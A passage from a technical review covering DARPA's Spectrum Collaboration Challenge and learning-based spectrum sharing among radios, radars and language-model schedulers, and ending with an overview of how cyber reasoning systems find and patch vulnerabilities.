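| Voice call | 36.5 kbit/s within 0.37 s | 4 | 10, 10, 10 |
| Position tracking | 0.26 kbit/s within 1 s | 1 | 1, 10, 11 |
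| Drone link | 11.2 kbit/s within 0.12 s | 4 | 0, 1, 1 |
| Smaller video | 402 kbit/s within 3 s | 5 | 0, 0, 7 |
| Larger video | 919 kbit/s within 3 s | 10 | 0, 1, 1 |
| Image file | 90% of the file within 10 s | 2 | 0, 1, 8 |

With a hold time of ten seconds, one bad second on a voice call loses a network eleven seconds of points, or 44 points in all. Short bursts of interference from a neighbour could therefore lower a network's score far more than the amount of lost data suggests. A voice call also earns almost nine times as many points per kilobit as one of the smaller videos, so a network short of spectrum would usually drop video first.

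### The shared message language

The teams and DARPA developed a common language for messages between networks. One radio in each network acted as its gateway, and a cable connected the gateways, so the messages took up no spectrum and every network received all of them. Three kinds of message mattered most for sharing:

- planned use of spectrum, as blocks of time and frequency, with details such as the transmitter's power or the fraction of the time it would be on the air
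- the location of each radio
- an estimate of how well the network was doing, along with the score it needed to reach.

In the first year, each of Zylinium's radios chose its frequencies by listening for quiet ones. Because the ten radios chose separately, their transmissions were scattered over the whole band, and other teams could hardly find a gap. From the second year on, the gateway collected its own radios' measurements and the plans that other teams sent in messages, then issued a short list of permitted channels. In a five-team match, it could use the positions the other teams reported to predict how strong the signal from each of their 40 radios would be at each of its own ten. It gave less weight to signals from distant networks, so two networks far enough apart could use the same frequencies.

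DARPA checked some of these claims. To qualify, a team had to show that its announcements matched its actual transmissions. Zylinium passed with an error of 0.17 inside its announced blocks (limit 0.39) and 0.05 outside them (limit 0.17). Shea also mentions "some" checks on reported scores. But a team that had reached the required score could report only that score, even if its actual score was higher. Bowyer, Greene and colleagues explain in *Reinforcement Learning for Mixed Cooperative/Competitive Dynamic Spectrum Access* that their team's software then could not tell how far its rivals had exceeded the required score.

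Reported locations seem to have gone unchecked, at least up to the 2018 event. Purdue University reports that other teams' positions and spectrum plans were often wrong, which made it harder to design a cooperative radio, and it asked DARPA to enforce accuracy. The teams did not intend all of these errors. Purdue's own reports were often inaccurate because its gateway lacked up-to-date information from the other nine radios, and the team came to suspect that DARPA was deliberately imitating GPS failures. Zylinium capped every calculated distance at 5,000 metres to limit the damage from absurd coordinates. Bowyer and colleagues also encountered two teams that reported high scores while achieving low ones, but could not tell whether the teams were bluffing or had a bug in their software.

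### The scoring rule

The rule that made rivals cooperate applied in each second of a match. Let $s_i$ be the points that team $i$ earns from its own flows in that second, and $T$ a threshold set by DARPA. The team's match score was

$$m_i = \begin{cases} s_i & \text{if every team reaches } T \\ \min_j s_j & \text{if any team is below } T \end{cases}$$

So every team received the worst team's score unless all of them passed the threshold, and then each kept its own.

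Suppose the threshold is 50 and five teams, A to E, have 80, 70, 60, 55 and 40 points. Because E is below 50, all five receive 40. If A gives up some channels, loses 15 points and lifts E to 52, all five teams are above the threshold, and A receives 65 instead of 40. B, C and D receive 70, 60 and 55 without having given up anything.

A would have gained even if its help had not brought E up to the threshold. If E had reached only 49, all five would have received 49, which is 9 more than before. While E is below the threshold, any points A scores above E's score don't increase what A receives, so A may as well give them up to help E.

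Once every network passes, A gains nothing if E's score climbs from 52 to 60, but if E's score slips to 49, A's drops from 65 to 49. A would therefore do best for itself by keeping E slightly above 50, with a margin for accidents, and taking all the remaining spectrum.

The threshold therefore determines how closely the teams' interests align. If it equals the highest possible score, every team always receives the lowest team's score, and the match is a game of pure common interest. Shea and Wong chose this setting for their later experiment. With a threshold of zero, each team would keep its own score and have no reason to care about the others' scores. DARPA's threshold lay in between, which made the contest a mixed-motive game.

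### Why the final rewarded aggression

In the knockout rounds, a team's standing depended on the sum of its match scores. Ten teams started, with five in a match, so a team that pulled down everyone in its own match also fell behind the teams playing elsewhere. (Embedded Intelligence Research writes that the last-placed team then went out. DARPA (2019) describes a head-to-head between the two lowest.)

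For the final round, DARPA changed the scoring to award points for rank, and the five remaining teams all played each other in every match. In the example, if A leaves E at 40, all five teams draw. If A makes its sacrifice, it scores 65 and comes second to B, which scores 70. A gains 25 points, but only rank now counts, so its sacrifice gives B the win. Whether A would prefer the draw depends on how the organisers divided points among tied teams, but B, C and D clearly do better by waiting for someone else to help E.

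Aggression also became less risky. Suppose all five teams have passed and E is last with 52. If E floods the band and pushes any team below 50, all five get the same score, and E moves from last place to a draw. Embedded Intelligence Research makes the same point about jamming in general. In the final, jamming all the other teams led to a draw at worst, while a modest score could lower a team's rank. Only a team in or near the lead had much to lose from a draw, so only such a team had a reason to keep the weakest team above the threshold.

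GatorWings, from the University of Florida, won the final and $2 million, one point ahead of MarmotE from Vanderbilt University. Zylinium came third. DARPA's programme manager, Paul Tilghman, credited the three teams with skilful collaboration. But the Zylinium team, describing the last months, wrote that it had "crafted a samurai sword for what was shaping up to be a gunfight", which suggests that it expected a more combative contest than its design was suited to.

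### How GatorWings chose its channels

GatorWings could use up to 40 overlapping channels, each 1 MHz wide, and ten time slots in a repeating frame, so a schedule had up to 400 places to fill. Ten radios form 90 sender-receiver pairs, which gave on the order of $90^{400}$ possible schedules. That was far too many to search, so the team split the decision into three steps.

1. Channel selection set how many channels to use, and which.
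2. Admission estimated how much of the schedule each flow would need on its particular link, and picked the combination of flows worth the most points that would still fit.
3. Scheduling gave urgent flows slots close enough together to meet their deadlines, fitted the others around them, and placed the transmissions on actual channels so that the weakest link was as good as possible.

Most of the interaction with rivals happened in channel selection. Bowyer and colleagues give the hand-written rules for a match against two other teams.

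| The two rivals | GatorWings' response |
|---|---|
| Both below the threshold and well behind GatorWings | Give up channels, more of them the further ahead it is |
| One above the threshold, the other far below | Keep the same number, but avoid the weak team's channels |
| At least one below, but all close to the threshold | Add one channel |
| Both above, neither reporting more than GatorWings | Add one channel |
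| Both above, at least one reporting more than GatorWings | Add many, in proportion to the gap |

The software filled its quota in a fixed order. It started with channels it already had to itself, then took unused channels, then those of teams that were ahead of it or above the threshold, and finally those that weaker teams relied on. It therefore took contested spectrum first from rivals that could tolerate the loss, which also slowed those rivals down.

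The team also built a version that learned the first step from experience. It could recognise opponents from the style of their messages, so it trained a separate agent for each one. The agent observed GatorWings' score and the rival's reported score (both relative to the threshold), whether this rival was the weakest, how much bandwidth the rival used, and how much of that GatorWings was using too. It then chose how much of the rival's bandwidth to occupy. After each step the agent updated a table of values with a method called SARSA:

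$$Q(S_t, A_t) \leftarrow Q(S_t, A_t) + \alpha\left[R_{t+1} + \gamma\, Q(S_{t+1}, A_{t+1}) - Q(S_t, A_t)\right]$$

$Q(S,A)$ estimates the total future reward from taking action $A$ in situation $S$. The reward $R$ is the match score, $\alpha$ sets the size of each correction, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. Although the team had rounded the observations coarsely, the table of $Q$ values still had 1.6 million entries, one for each of 20 actions in 80,000 situations. Practice matches filled only part of the table, and a small neural network estimated the rest.

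Bowyer and colleagues found ten pairs of practice matches in which the two versions had met the same opponents. The results were about equal in five pairs, the hand-written rules did better in four, and the learned version did better in one. The comparison is rough because the teams did not always start from the same positions, and a network between two others suffers more interference than one at the edge. In one pair, both opponents reported high scores but achieved low ones. The hand-written rules relied on the reports and took more channels, while the learned version took few. This difference did not affect the outcome, since neither opponent ever passed the threshold and both versions scored very poorly.

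GatorWings had gone back to its hand-written rules, although DARPA credited the team with using reinforcement learning when it announced the result. Shea, the team's co-leader, explains that opponents changed their strategies quickly in the last few weeks, and the learning algorithm couldn't adapt because its training was already over. The team had also never had enough training data. An engineer could rewrite a rule in an afternoon, but new training data had to come from matches on a single, heavily booked emulator.

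### Zylinium's two thresholds

Zylinium also relied on rules. Its master radio checked the other teams' reported scores once a second. If the weakest team had more than 75% of the required score, Zylinium's radios began to use much more spectrum than their traffic needed. If Zylinium was still earning less than 80% of the score its planning software expected, several of its radios then transmitted at the same time on different frequencies. This let each radio send with more power, which strengthened its own links and increased interference to the other teams.

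Zylinium stepped down one level every three seconds when the weakest team dropped below 75%. But when Zylinium was itself the weakest, it went straight to the most aggressive level, however badly the other teams were doing.

With a required score of 50, the 75% mark is 37.5, so in the earlier example Zylinium would turn aggressive while E was still at 40 and every team was receiving E's score. A second rule limited the harm to E. In aggressive mode, Zylinium ignored the spectrum plans of teams above the threshold but still avoided the channels of teams below it. In one practice match in a 20 MHz band, its use jumped from 7 MHz to 17 MHz each time the weakest team passed the 75% mark, and fell back when that team's score dropped.

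IEEE Spectrum reports that this behaviour was called "Hulk Mode" at the final. GatorWings had a "Competition Mode" that hoarded spectrum from other teams that were doing well, and Shea lists "channels to jam" among the things his team's radio could adapt. Both modes followed from the scoring rule, since a team that kept the weakest network alive could take as much spectrum as it liked from the strong ones. Embedded Intelligence Research attributes Zylinium's third place mainly to realising too late how aggressive the other teams would be.

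SCATTER, a team from Ghent, Antwerp and Rutgers, had its network aim for a score slightly above the second-weakest team's while the group was below the threshold, according to *Dynamic and Collaborative Spectrum Sharing* by Giannoulis, Donato and colleagues. This kept SCATTER from becoming the weakest team and left spectrum for the others. Once every team had passed the threshold, SCATTER's network added flows one batch at a time to maximise its own score.

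In the 2018 event, Purdue's radios gave up too much spectrum. They narrowed their channels whenever another team was doing worse, and at the start of each phase some team always was. By the time Purdue's own results suffered and its radios tried to widen their channels again, rival teams had occupied most of the band. For a second attempt, the team set a minimum channel width of 288 kHz, which it would keep however badly others were doing, and improved how its radios coped with interference. It then passed the test it had failed, but because it made both changes at once, the minimum width may explain only part of the improvement.

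### The claimed gains and their baselines

The contest's clearest comparison with ordinary spectrum management was a test in which five networks first worked in fixed allocations of 5 MHz each. DARPA then removed the divisions and let them share the spectrum freely. To win, a team had to beat its own earlier result while the four other networks also beat theirs. Hill reports that each team had five attempts. DARPA paid six teams $750,000 each for succeeding (DARPA, 2018).

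This is good evidence that open sharing can leave five networks better off at the same time. It doesn't show the size of a typical gain, because a team could fail some of its attempts and still win the prize. The baseline was also rigid, giving every network the same 5 MHz throughout, regardless of its traffic or its distance from the others. A database that reassigned channels as demand changed would have been harder to beat.

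The figures from the 2019 final are larger and harder to interpret. IEEE Spectrum writes that in some matches five networks together sent "over 200 or 300 percent more data" than today's rigid allocations permit, which means three or four times as much. RCR Wireless reports 3.5 times as many signals as with static or coarse sharing. Neither article gives an average over all matches or explains how DARPA calculated the baseline. Both also say the radios outperformed LTE, the 4G phone standard, but give no details of the comparison.

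It is unclear how much of the gain came from the messages, since radios can also share a band by listening. Zylinium found that its scores were much worse when it switched off the part of its software that used other teams' messages, although its report shows only one plotted comparison. The contest itself could not be run without the language because, according to *SC2 CIL* by Stojadinovic, de Figueiredo and colleagues, Colosseum had no way to disable it for all the teams in a match.

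### A separate test of announcements

Stojadinovic and colleagues, from Rutgers and Ghent, therefore built a simpler experiment with real radios. Pairs of one transmitter and one receiver shared 32 channels, and each pair picked a channel at random in every one-second slot. If two pairs picked the same one, more than 99% of their packets failed. In half of the runs, the pairs received each other's choices in advance. A pair with $N$ others on its channel then transmitted with probability $1/(N+1)$ and otherwise stayed silent for that slot. The researchers ran 500 rounds of 60 slots and reported total throughput gains of 4 to 12%.

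These percentages are easy to misread, but they can be checked from the rules of the experiment. Without announcements, a pair succeeds if none of the other $n-1$ pairs picks its channel, which has probability $(31/32)^{n-1}$. With announcements, a pair that shares its channel with $N$ others gets through if it transmits and they all hold back. Its chance of success is therefore

$$\sum_{N=0}^{n-1} P(N)\,\frac{1}{N+1}\left(\frac{N}{N+1}\right)^{N}$$

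where $P(N)$ is the probability that exactly $N$ others pick the same channel, and the last factor counts as 1 when $N$ is 0. The last column below shows what perfect coordination could achieve.

| Pairs | Without announcements | With announcements | Gain in percentage points | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 80.1% | 84.9% | 4.8 | 100% |
| 16 | 62.1% | 70.7% | 8.6 | 100% |
| 28 | 42.4% | 54.5% | 12.0 | 100% |
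| 40 | 29.0% | 42.6% | 13.6 | 80% |

The measured gains, about 5 for 8 pairs and above 12 for 40, match the percentage-point column. Relative to what the pairs achieved before, the improvement is larger, at about 6% for 8 pairs and 47% for 40.

The back-off rule wastes most of the information in the announcements. Eight pairs that know each other's plans could easily avoid collisions by taking different channels out of the 32 available. Under this rule, they can only stay silent or risk a collision on the channel they first picked. The researchers call the rule naive and expect better methods to gain more. Their test probably understates how much announcements could help honest networks, and it doesn't cover false announcements or rivals that exploit announcements.

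The paper contradicts itself on whether announcements make throughput steadier. According to its results section, they reduce the variance between runs when few pairs compete and increase it when many do. The conclusion states in one sentence that they increase the variance and reduce uncertainty about how many transmissions will succeed. The results section is more specific and explains the pattern. Variance peaked at 24 pairs without announcements and at 32 with them, so at high demand the variance with announcements was still near its peak.

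### Colosseum and autonomous sharing after 2019

After the final, Colosseum moved to Northeastern University in Boston, where it became a national research facility supported by the National Science Foundation. GatorWings' leaders returned to Colosseum to test five identical copies of their network, which scored 48% higher with a learned policy than with equal fixed shares. Some teams planned to use their decision software to manage standard 5G radios at POWDER, an outdoor test site in Salt Lake City.

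Direct negotiation between rival networks has made less progress outside the laboratory. By 2026, the main spectrum-sharing schemes that regulators were running or extending, CBRS and automated frequency coordination at 6 GHz, still relied on databases. According to IEEE Spectrum, Julius Knapp, then the FCC's chief engineer, said at the final that networks have to reveal how they use their spectrum to negotiate, and companies may not want competitors to know. CBRS partly avoids this problem because base stations report to a database company rather than directly to rival operators.

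Shea concluded that existing technology could manage spectrum within seconds and without central control, but that incentives and enforcement needed much more work. In the contest, DARPA wrote the scoring rule, ran the emulator and could compare a team's announcements with its transmissions. Commercial operators earn money from their own customers, and an operator that ruins its neighbour's service does not automatically share the loss, as a contest team could.

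## How agents learn to share spectrum

Suppose five radios share one channel, each always has a packet to send, and a time slot carries a packet only if exactly one radio transmits in it. If each radio transmits with probability 1/5, independently of the others, a packet gets through with probability

$$5 \times \tfrac{1}{5} \times \left(\tfrac{4}{5}\right)^4 = 0.41$$

Of all slots, 33% stay empty and 26% hold a collision, and no other transmission probability shared by all the radios would get more packets through. If the radios took turns, every slot would carry a packet, and each radio would get through in 20% of the slots instead of about 8%. A central timetable could arrange this, and learning agents try to come close to the same result without one.

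### A radio that learns from acknowledgements

*Deep Multi-User Reinforcement Learning for Distributed Dynamic Spectrum Access* (Naparstek and Cohen, 2017) was an early attempt to use deep neural networks to share spectrum. Its radios do not listen to the channel. After transmitting, a radio finds out only whether its receiver acknowledged the packet.

1. The radio feeds a neural network its last action, whether an acknowledgement arrived, and the capacity of each channel.
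2. A memory layer combines this with earlier slots. One slot reveals little, because a missing acknowledgement means only that some other radio used the same channel, and a radio that stayed silent finds out nothing.
3. The network puts out a value $Q$ for each channel and one for staying silent. The radio usually takes the action with the highest value but sometimes tries another.
4. The radio receives a reward, in the simplest version 1 for a delivered packet and 0 otherwise.
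5. During training, a computer moves the $Q$ of the chosen action towards $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. (The SARSA rule that GatorWings tried uses the action that the agent actually takes next.)

All the training happens on one central computer, which simulates every radio through 10,000 rounds of 16 games, each 50 slots long. Each real radio would then receive a copy of the trained network. The network's weights stay fixed in operation, perhaps for months, and only the state of its memory layer changes in response to what the other radios do.

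In simulated groups of 3 to 11 radios, the trained radios got packets through in almost 80% of slots without needing to know how many radios there were. If each radio instead transmitted independently with the best probability, packets would get through in 39% to 44% of slots, and setting that probability would require knowing the number of radios.

### What the reward teaches

Rewarding each radio for its own deliveries creates the same problem as with two competing networks on one channel. When five radios share a channel and each transmits with probability 1/5, each gets through in 8% of slots. If one of them starts transmitting in every slot, it gets through 41% of the time and the others get nothing. Once all five do this, no radio can improve its own result by backing off, because the other four still collide. Naparstek and Cohen prove that constant transmission is an equilibrium whenever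 radios outnumber channels.

The remedy is to estimate the $Q$ values as if every radio followed the same policy. If each of five radios transmits with a fixed probability $p$, a radio's chance of success is $p(1-p)^4$, which is highest at $p = 1/5$, so the estimates no longer favour transmitting more often than that. This protects the channel only as long as every radio runs the common network. An owner who loads different software can still gain at the others' expense.

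Throughput also doesn't show which radios get to transmit. In one simulation, 100 radios shared 50 channels. Training on the total number of deliveries often produced the simplest efficient solution, in which some radios transmit all the time and the rest never do. Training on each radio's own deliveries gave unequal shares, but every radio got some. To get nearly equal shares, the researchers made radio $n$'s latest delivery worth $1/M_n$, where $M_n$ is its number of deliveries so far, and rewarded every radio with the sum of these values across all radios. A radio's first packet then adds 1 and its hundredth adds 0.01, so the shared reward increases most when radios with the fewest deliveries get to transmit. All three rewards led to channel throughput of almost 80%.

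### Learning alone, training together and sending messages

When several radios learn at once, each has to adapt to others whose behaviour keeps changing. Suppose radios A and B both find channel 3 free and learn to use it. They collide, both learn to avoid it, and channel 3 goes idle. By then, what each has learned about the other is out of date. Credit assignment is also difficult. If the reward is the team's total, a radio that caused a collision on one channel is still rewarded for the packets that others delivered elsewhere.

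Researchers can let every radio learn alone, or train the radios together and then let them act separately. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) describes algorithms of the second kind, which use all agents' observations and actions during training but not in operation. Radios may also exchange messages while they operate.

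| | Learning alone | Central training, separate execution | Messages in operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving targets | Every update changes the others' surroundings | The trainer can see all the changes, and policies can stay fixed in use | Radios can learn each other's plans before acting |
| Credit assignment | A radio sees its own result but not the harm it does | The trainer can estimate each radio's effect on the total | Neighbours can report the harm |
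| Fairness | Often depends on who settles first | The designer can write it into the reward | Radios can agree on shares, if their reports are true |
| Scaling | No shared computer, but more learners disturb each other | Identical radios can share one network | Traffic grows with the number of neighbours |

Naparstek and Cohen compared their trained radios with two protocols in which a radio tells its neighbours whenever it changes its channel or transmission probability. The trained radios reached fairer rates without exchanging messages. Messages could still help trained radios, since neither protocol used a trained network. In the experiment by Stojadinovic and colleagues, eight pairs of radios that knew each other's plans could have avoided every collision.

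Central training is awkward for rival owners because they would have to hand over their records. Baziza Paz, Cohen and Cohen (2026), in *Federated Agentic AI for Interference-Aware Adaptive Spectrum Coordination*, avoid this by sharing only model weights. In their simulation, each wireless network's manager picks one of ten partly overlapping channels and sees what fraction of its own users would get a good enough signal on each. In every training round, a manager makes 20 channel choices, updates its model ten times from its own stored experience, and sends the model (about 36,000 numbers) to a server that averages all the models. One version keeps the models from drifting apart by penalizing them for moving away from the last average. The researchers acknowledge that keeping the raw data local does not formally guarantee privacy.

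The score is the average of the mean quality over all networks and the quality of the worst-served one. With up to seven networks, the range used in training, central training scores about 0.99, the shared models score 0.98, and a simple rule that moves to a neighbouring channel when this clearly helps scores 0.94. With 8 to 15 networks, the scores fall to 0.86, about 0.85 and 0.62, respectively. Sharing models therefore does almost as well as central training here, and learning helps mainly when the band is crowded.

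This problem is easier than it looks because the managers choose one after another, so two cannot move into the same gap at once, and because they all run the same model. Only the score measures fairness. The reward covers a manager's own users and a small bonus for staying put, with no penalty for harming a neighbour.

### Radars that learn separately

The radars that Elliott and colleagues study share no model, no training computer and no messages. Each picks its frequencies within 100 MHz, transmits for one snapshot and listens for the next 19. Its reward for the whole cycle is

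$$R = B_r - \alpha B_c - \sum_{k=1}^{19} \frac{\alpha B_{c,k}}{30} - \beta\,|B_r - \bar{B}| - \beta\,|f - \bar{f}|$$

- $B_r$ is the bandwidth that the pulse used without collision. Radars want it wide, because a 60 MHz pulse can separate targets 2.5 metres apart in range and a 10 MHz pulse only those 15 metres apart.
- $\alpha B_c$ is the penalty for the part of the pulse that hit another user's frequencies or fell outside the band. The weight $\alpha$ is 30.3.
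- The sum charges a thirtieth of that rate for overlap with others in each listening snapshot. If the overlap lasts through all 19, it adds 63% of the pulse penalty.
- The last two terms, with $\beta$ at 0.5, penalise departures from the average bandwidth $\bar{B}$ and centre frequency $\bar{f}$ over the current run of 256 pulses. A radar measures speed by comparing the echoes of successive pulses, and changes between pulses distort the comparison.

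Because $\alpha$ is large, one more megahertz is worth taking only if its chance of a collision is below about 3%, even before counting the listening penalty.

A radar's frequencies stay reserved between its pulses, so a second radar that transmits on them takes the full penalty, while the owner takes at most the smaller listening penalty. This makes physical sense because the owner is listening for faint echoes. But the first radar to claim frequencies owns them, so a radar that happens to start earlier has an advantage.

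The study compares these methods:

- Sense-and-avoid takes the widest gap in the latest snapshot.
- Random static picks 10 to 30 MHz at the start and never moves.
- DQN is a deep Q-network like Naparstek and Cohen's, limited to three bandwidths and 32 centre frequencies.
- PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts its policy directly, in small steps, and can choose any bandwidth from about 10 MHz up.
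- M-FOS, the proposed method, has the same freedom as PPO. A genetic algorithm keeps five combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, retains the best and mutates them.

M-FOS stands for model-free opponent shaping, but the genetic algorithm here tunes only the agent's own learning and exploration. A version without the genetic algorithm did worse in most of the environments tested.

### From one radar to five

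Sense-and-avoid had the best average reward in all five tests with a single radar. The recorded traffic changes slowly compared with how often snapshots were taken, so the latest snapshot usually predicts the next and learning adds little. The ranking reversed when three copies of the same method shared the band. These are the averages, in MHz, for one recording at 2.4 to 2.5 GHz.

| Method | Alone: bandwidth used | Alone: colliding | Three copies: bandwidth used | Three copies: colliding |
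|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sense-and-avoid | 61.1 | 0.2 | 61.1 | 40.7 |
| PPO | 60.2 | 2.8 | 42.6 | 13.9 |
| DQN | 12.4 | 0.5 | 12.3 | 3.2 |
| M-FOS | 16.8 | 0.4 | 10.2 | 2.0 |

Sense-and-avoid fails here because the gap it finds is often a set of frequencies reserved by another radar that is between pulses. Elliott and colleagues accept that a longer memory would partly fix this, but they did not test a version with a memory of the last 20 snapshots, which would have been a fairer comparison.

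M-FOS avoids collisions largely by using less bandwidth. Its three copies together used about 30 of the 100 MHz, and in the simulated band they settled at exactly the minimum width. Using so little bandwidth suits the reward, but it reduces the radars' range resolution.

In this recording, a team of one PPO, one DQN and one M-FOS radar used slightly more bandwidth than three M-FOS copies (12.8 MHz each) and had fewer collisions (1.2 MHz). The paper nevertheless reports a better average reward for the M-FOS copies, −0.05 against −0.56 for the mixed team. The two rewards seem to be on different scales. With bandwidth as a fraction of the band, the reward formula gives roughly −0.5 for the mixed team, close to the reported value, but about −0.9 for the M-FOS copies. The paper probably averages some rewards per snapshot and others per pulse.

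In the five-agent test, one radar of each type shared the band. The totals over the evaluation period were:

| Method | 2.4–2.5 GHz recording | 2.59–2.69 GHz recording | Simulated traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-FOS | −1,213 | −9,599 | −1,049 |
| PPO | −6,603 | −10,690 | −27,498 |
| Random static | −7,713 | −15,196 | −4,386 |
| DQN | −11,894 | −14,001 | −6,495 |
| Sense-and-avoid | −125,317 | −133,174 | −217,405 |

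M-FOS came first each time, though by only about 10% in the second recording. A radar that never senses the spectrum beat DQN in two of the three bands and PPO in one. Every total is negative, so a radar that never transmitted would have scored higher, but the rules do not allow that. The paper presents this as a representative experiment. The first-come rule could easily reorder the middle places in another run.

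### Recordings, live operation and unfamiliar partners

The "real" traffic in these tests comes from recordings that the researchers made in two campus buildings. At 10.24 microseconds per snapshot, the recordings last between 10 and 42 seconds. The agents trained on four-fifths of each recording and were evaluated on the rest, which is about two seconds for the shortest recording.

The Wi-Fi traffic is recorded, so it does not respond to the radars. A live Wi-Fi device that lost a packet to a radar pulse would wait and send it again, which would change the traffic the radar encounters next. The radars exist only in software, and any overlap in frequency counts as a collision, however far apart two radars are. Elliott and colleagues call the work an intermediate step towards live tests.

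A radar that trained while in use would also interfere with other users for hours. PPO needed about 300,000 runs of 256 pulses to settle among other radars, or 110,000 if it had first trained with no other radars present. In real time, those runs would take about 4.4 and 1.6 hours.

The nearest evidence on whether trained agents can work with unfamiliar partners comes from the start of the radars' second round of training, when agents that had only trained alone were first put together. PPO's average reward was then about −8, better than an untrained agent's −28, but it took another 25,000 runs to reach −1. The mixed team doesn't test this, because its members trained together in the same environment. Baziza Paz and colleagues added more networks, but these were all copies of one model, so their experiment tests a denser band rather than unfamiliar partners.

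Training with partners could even make it harder for agents to coordinate with unfamiliar ones at first. Suppose two pairs of radios have each learned to alternate, with one radio taking the odd slots and its partner the even ones. If the two odd-slot radios are then paired, they collide in every odd slot and leave the even slots empty until one of them adapts. A proper test would train teams separately, freeze their policies and then mix the teams' members. The Spectrum Collaboration Challenge came close to this by accident, and GatorWings went back to hand-written rules when its opponents changed.

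### Language models as schedulers and bidders

*LLM-Driven Large-Scale Spectrum Access* (Yang, Gao and Zhang, 2026) uses a language model for a slower and more central task. In the paper's simulated cell, a base station assigns channels to all the users who currently want to transmit. It summarises the state of the cell in a prompt, and a 7-billion-parameter model writes Python code that produces the assignment. A list of 400 assignments would hardly fit within the model's output limit, so at the largest scale the code must compute most of them. A fixed program then repairs errors by removing invalid assignments, giving each contested channel to the user with the highest rate on it, and putting the remaining users on free channels.

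The researchers train the model by having it write eight answers to the same prompt and running each one without repairs. Training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. The score rewards valid code, high throughput compared with a random assignment, and answers that are not too short.

Each decision takes 7.2 to 7.8 seconds. That is far too slow for choosing slots, but it would be fast enough for a database such as the one in CBRS, which has about four minutes to move base stations off a radar's channel. The main baseline is Kuhn–Munkres, a classical algorithm for matching users to channels. The researchers split the large problems into groups for it and gave it the same 7.5 seconds.

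| Active users | Channels | Language model | Grouped matching | Random | Model against matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,000 | 26,545 | 27,703 | 20,713 | −4.2% |
| 300 | 1,500 | 41,891 | 38,540 | 32,702 | +8.7% |
| 400 | 2,000 | 55,099 | 53,096 | 43,159 | +3.8% |

The gain in the middle row depends on prompt length. With a limit of 1,024 or 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words) instead of 2,048, the model's throughput falls to 36,254 or 37,158, respectively, both below that of grouped matching.

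It is also unclear why the matching algorithm needed groups. Yang and colleagues argue that the problem is intractable because users on the same channel interfere with each other, but their own constraints allow only one user per channel, so this never happens. Without that interference, the task is a standard matching problem, which the Kuhn–Munkres algorithm solves exactly. For 400 users and 2,000 channels, that takes on the order of 320 million steps, or roughly a second on an ordinary processor.

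The small tests also raise doubts about the measurements. With ten channels and two active users, Kuhn–Munkres scores 11% below an exhaustive search, although an exact method should match it. In two other settings, DQN scores above the exhaustive search, which is impossible if both were tested on the same cases. An advantage of 4% to 9% over a handicapped version of the baseline is therefore weak evidence for the language model. DQN and PPO don't provide a meaningful comparison at larger scale because they ran out of memory with 12 users and 15 channels. Both had to choose a complete assignment for all active users at once, and the number of possible assignments grows very quickly as users and channels are added. Naparstek and Cohen avoided this problem by letting each radio choose only for itself.

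*BLAST* (Abognah and Basir, 2026) simulates a market in which language models bid for spectrum instead of assigning it. Each operator has an agent that buys and sells temporary rights to a frequency band in a given area. Programs on a shared ledger run the auctions and keep the bids private. The best results came from the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A bidder that values a channel at 10 and faces a best rival bid of 8 pays 8 whether it bids 9, 10 or 12, so it gains nothing by hiding its true value. If the winner paid its own bid, it would want to bid less than 10, and a rival that values the channel less might win.

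The second-price auction captured up to 71% of the theoretical gain from trade. Truthful bidding should capture all of it, so either the agents did not always bid their true values or some worthwhile trades never took place. Abognah and Basir also report more competition, less concentrated ownership and higher total welfare than with agents that follow simple fixed rules. But the best strategy in a second-price auction is to bid what the channel is worth, which is also a simple fixed rule, so a language model can help only by estimating that worth or deciding when to trade.

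## How cyber reasoning systems find and patch vulnerabilities

DARPA ran its first contest for cyber reasoning systems, the Cyber Grand Challenge, from 2014 to 2016. The systems had to search and repair compiled programs without access to the source code. Team Atlanta, which won the next contest, notes that the programs ran on an artificial operating system with only seven system calls (the requests a program can make to its operating system). *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (Xu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two of the entrants, Mayhem and Mechanical Phish, as rigid pipelines that relied mainly on fuzzing and symbolic execution. Symbolic execution treats the input as an unknown, collects the conditions that send the program down a certain path, and solves them. It can therefore find a specific eight-byte value that a fuzzer would almost never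 guess.

A patch can slow a program or remove some of its functions, and the 2016 scoring deducted points for both. A system can make a program safer without analysing any particular flaw, for instance by adding a check before every memory access, but this slows every access. It can also remove a function that it cannot repair. In the second contest, a patch still had to leave the program's functions intact, but loss of speed no longer affected the score.

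### One flaw from first suspicion to report

The second contest, the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), used real open-source programs in C and Java, with their source code. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account, based on the code of all seven finalists and the contest's database. Many of these researchers had competed in AIxCC, the largest group on the winning team, and others had organised it. They sent drafts to every finalist, and three finalists confirmed the drafts.

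A cyber reasoning system first looks for suspicious code. A static analyser reads the code without running it. In the earlier example of the message handler with room for only 64 bytes, the analyser flags the copy because its length comes from outside the program. It also flags many harmless lines, so language models read the flagged code and discard or rank the candidates. In RoboDuck, the system built by the security company Theori, the classifying agent can use the probability that the language model assigned to its own answer as a measure of confidence, which takes little computation. Two other systems combine weighted votes from several tools and models.

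The search is much smaller if the system is given the latest code change. In two-thirds of the scored challenges, the system received a recent change and had to find a flaw that was not there before. The changes with planted flaws were 163 to 1,407 lines long, in repositories of up to 4.9 million lines.

Fuzzing comes next, or at the same time. It needs a harness, a small program that feeds each generated input to the part of the software under test. Good starting inputs make it faster. If the message handler checks a header before copying, almost every random message fails that check and never reaches the flaw. Six of the seven teams therefore had language models produce starting inputs, mostly by writing short Python scripts that output the right format. The fuzzer varies these inputs until one message has a length field above 64. A sanitizer, a set of extra checks compiled into the program,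 then stops the run at the first write outside the permitted space.

Five teams also had agents write proofs of vulnerability directly. Three of these teams split the job, with one agent looking for an input that reaches the suspicious line and another adjusting it until it triggers the flaw. The systems pass failed attempts to the fuzzers as new starting inputs, since many of them come close to working.

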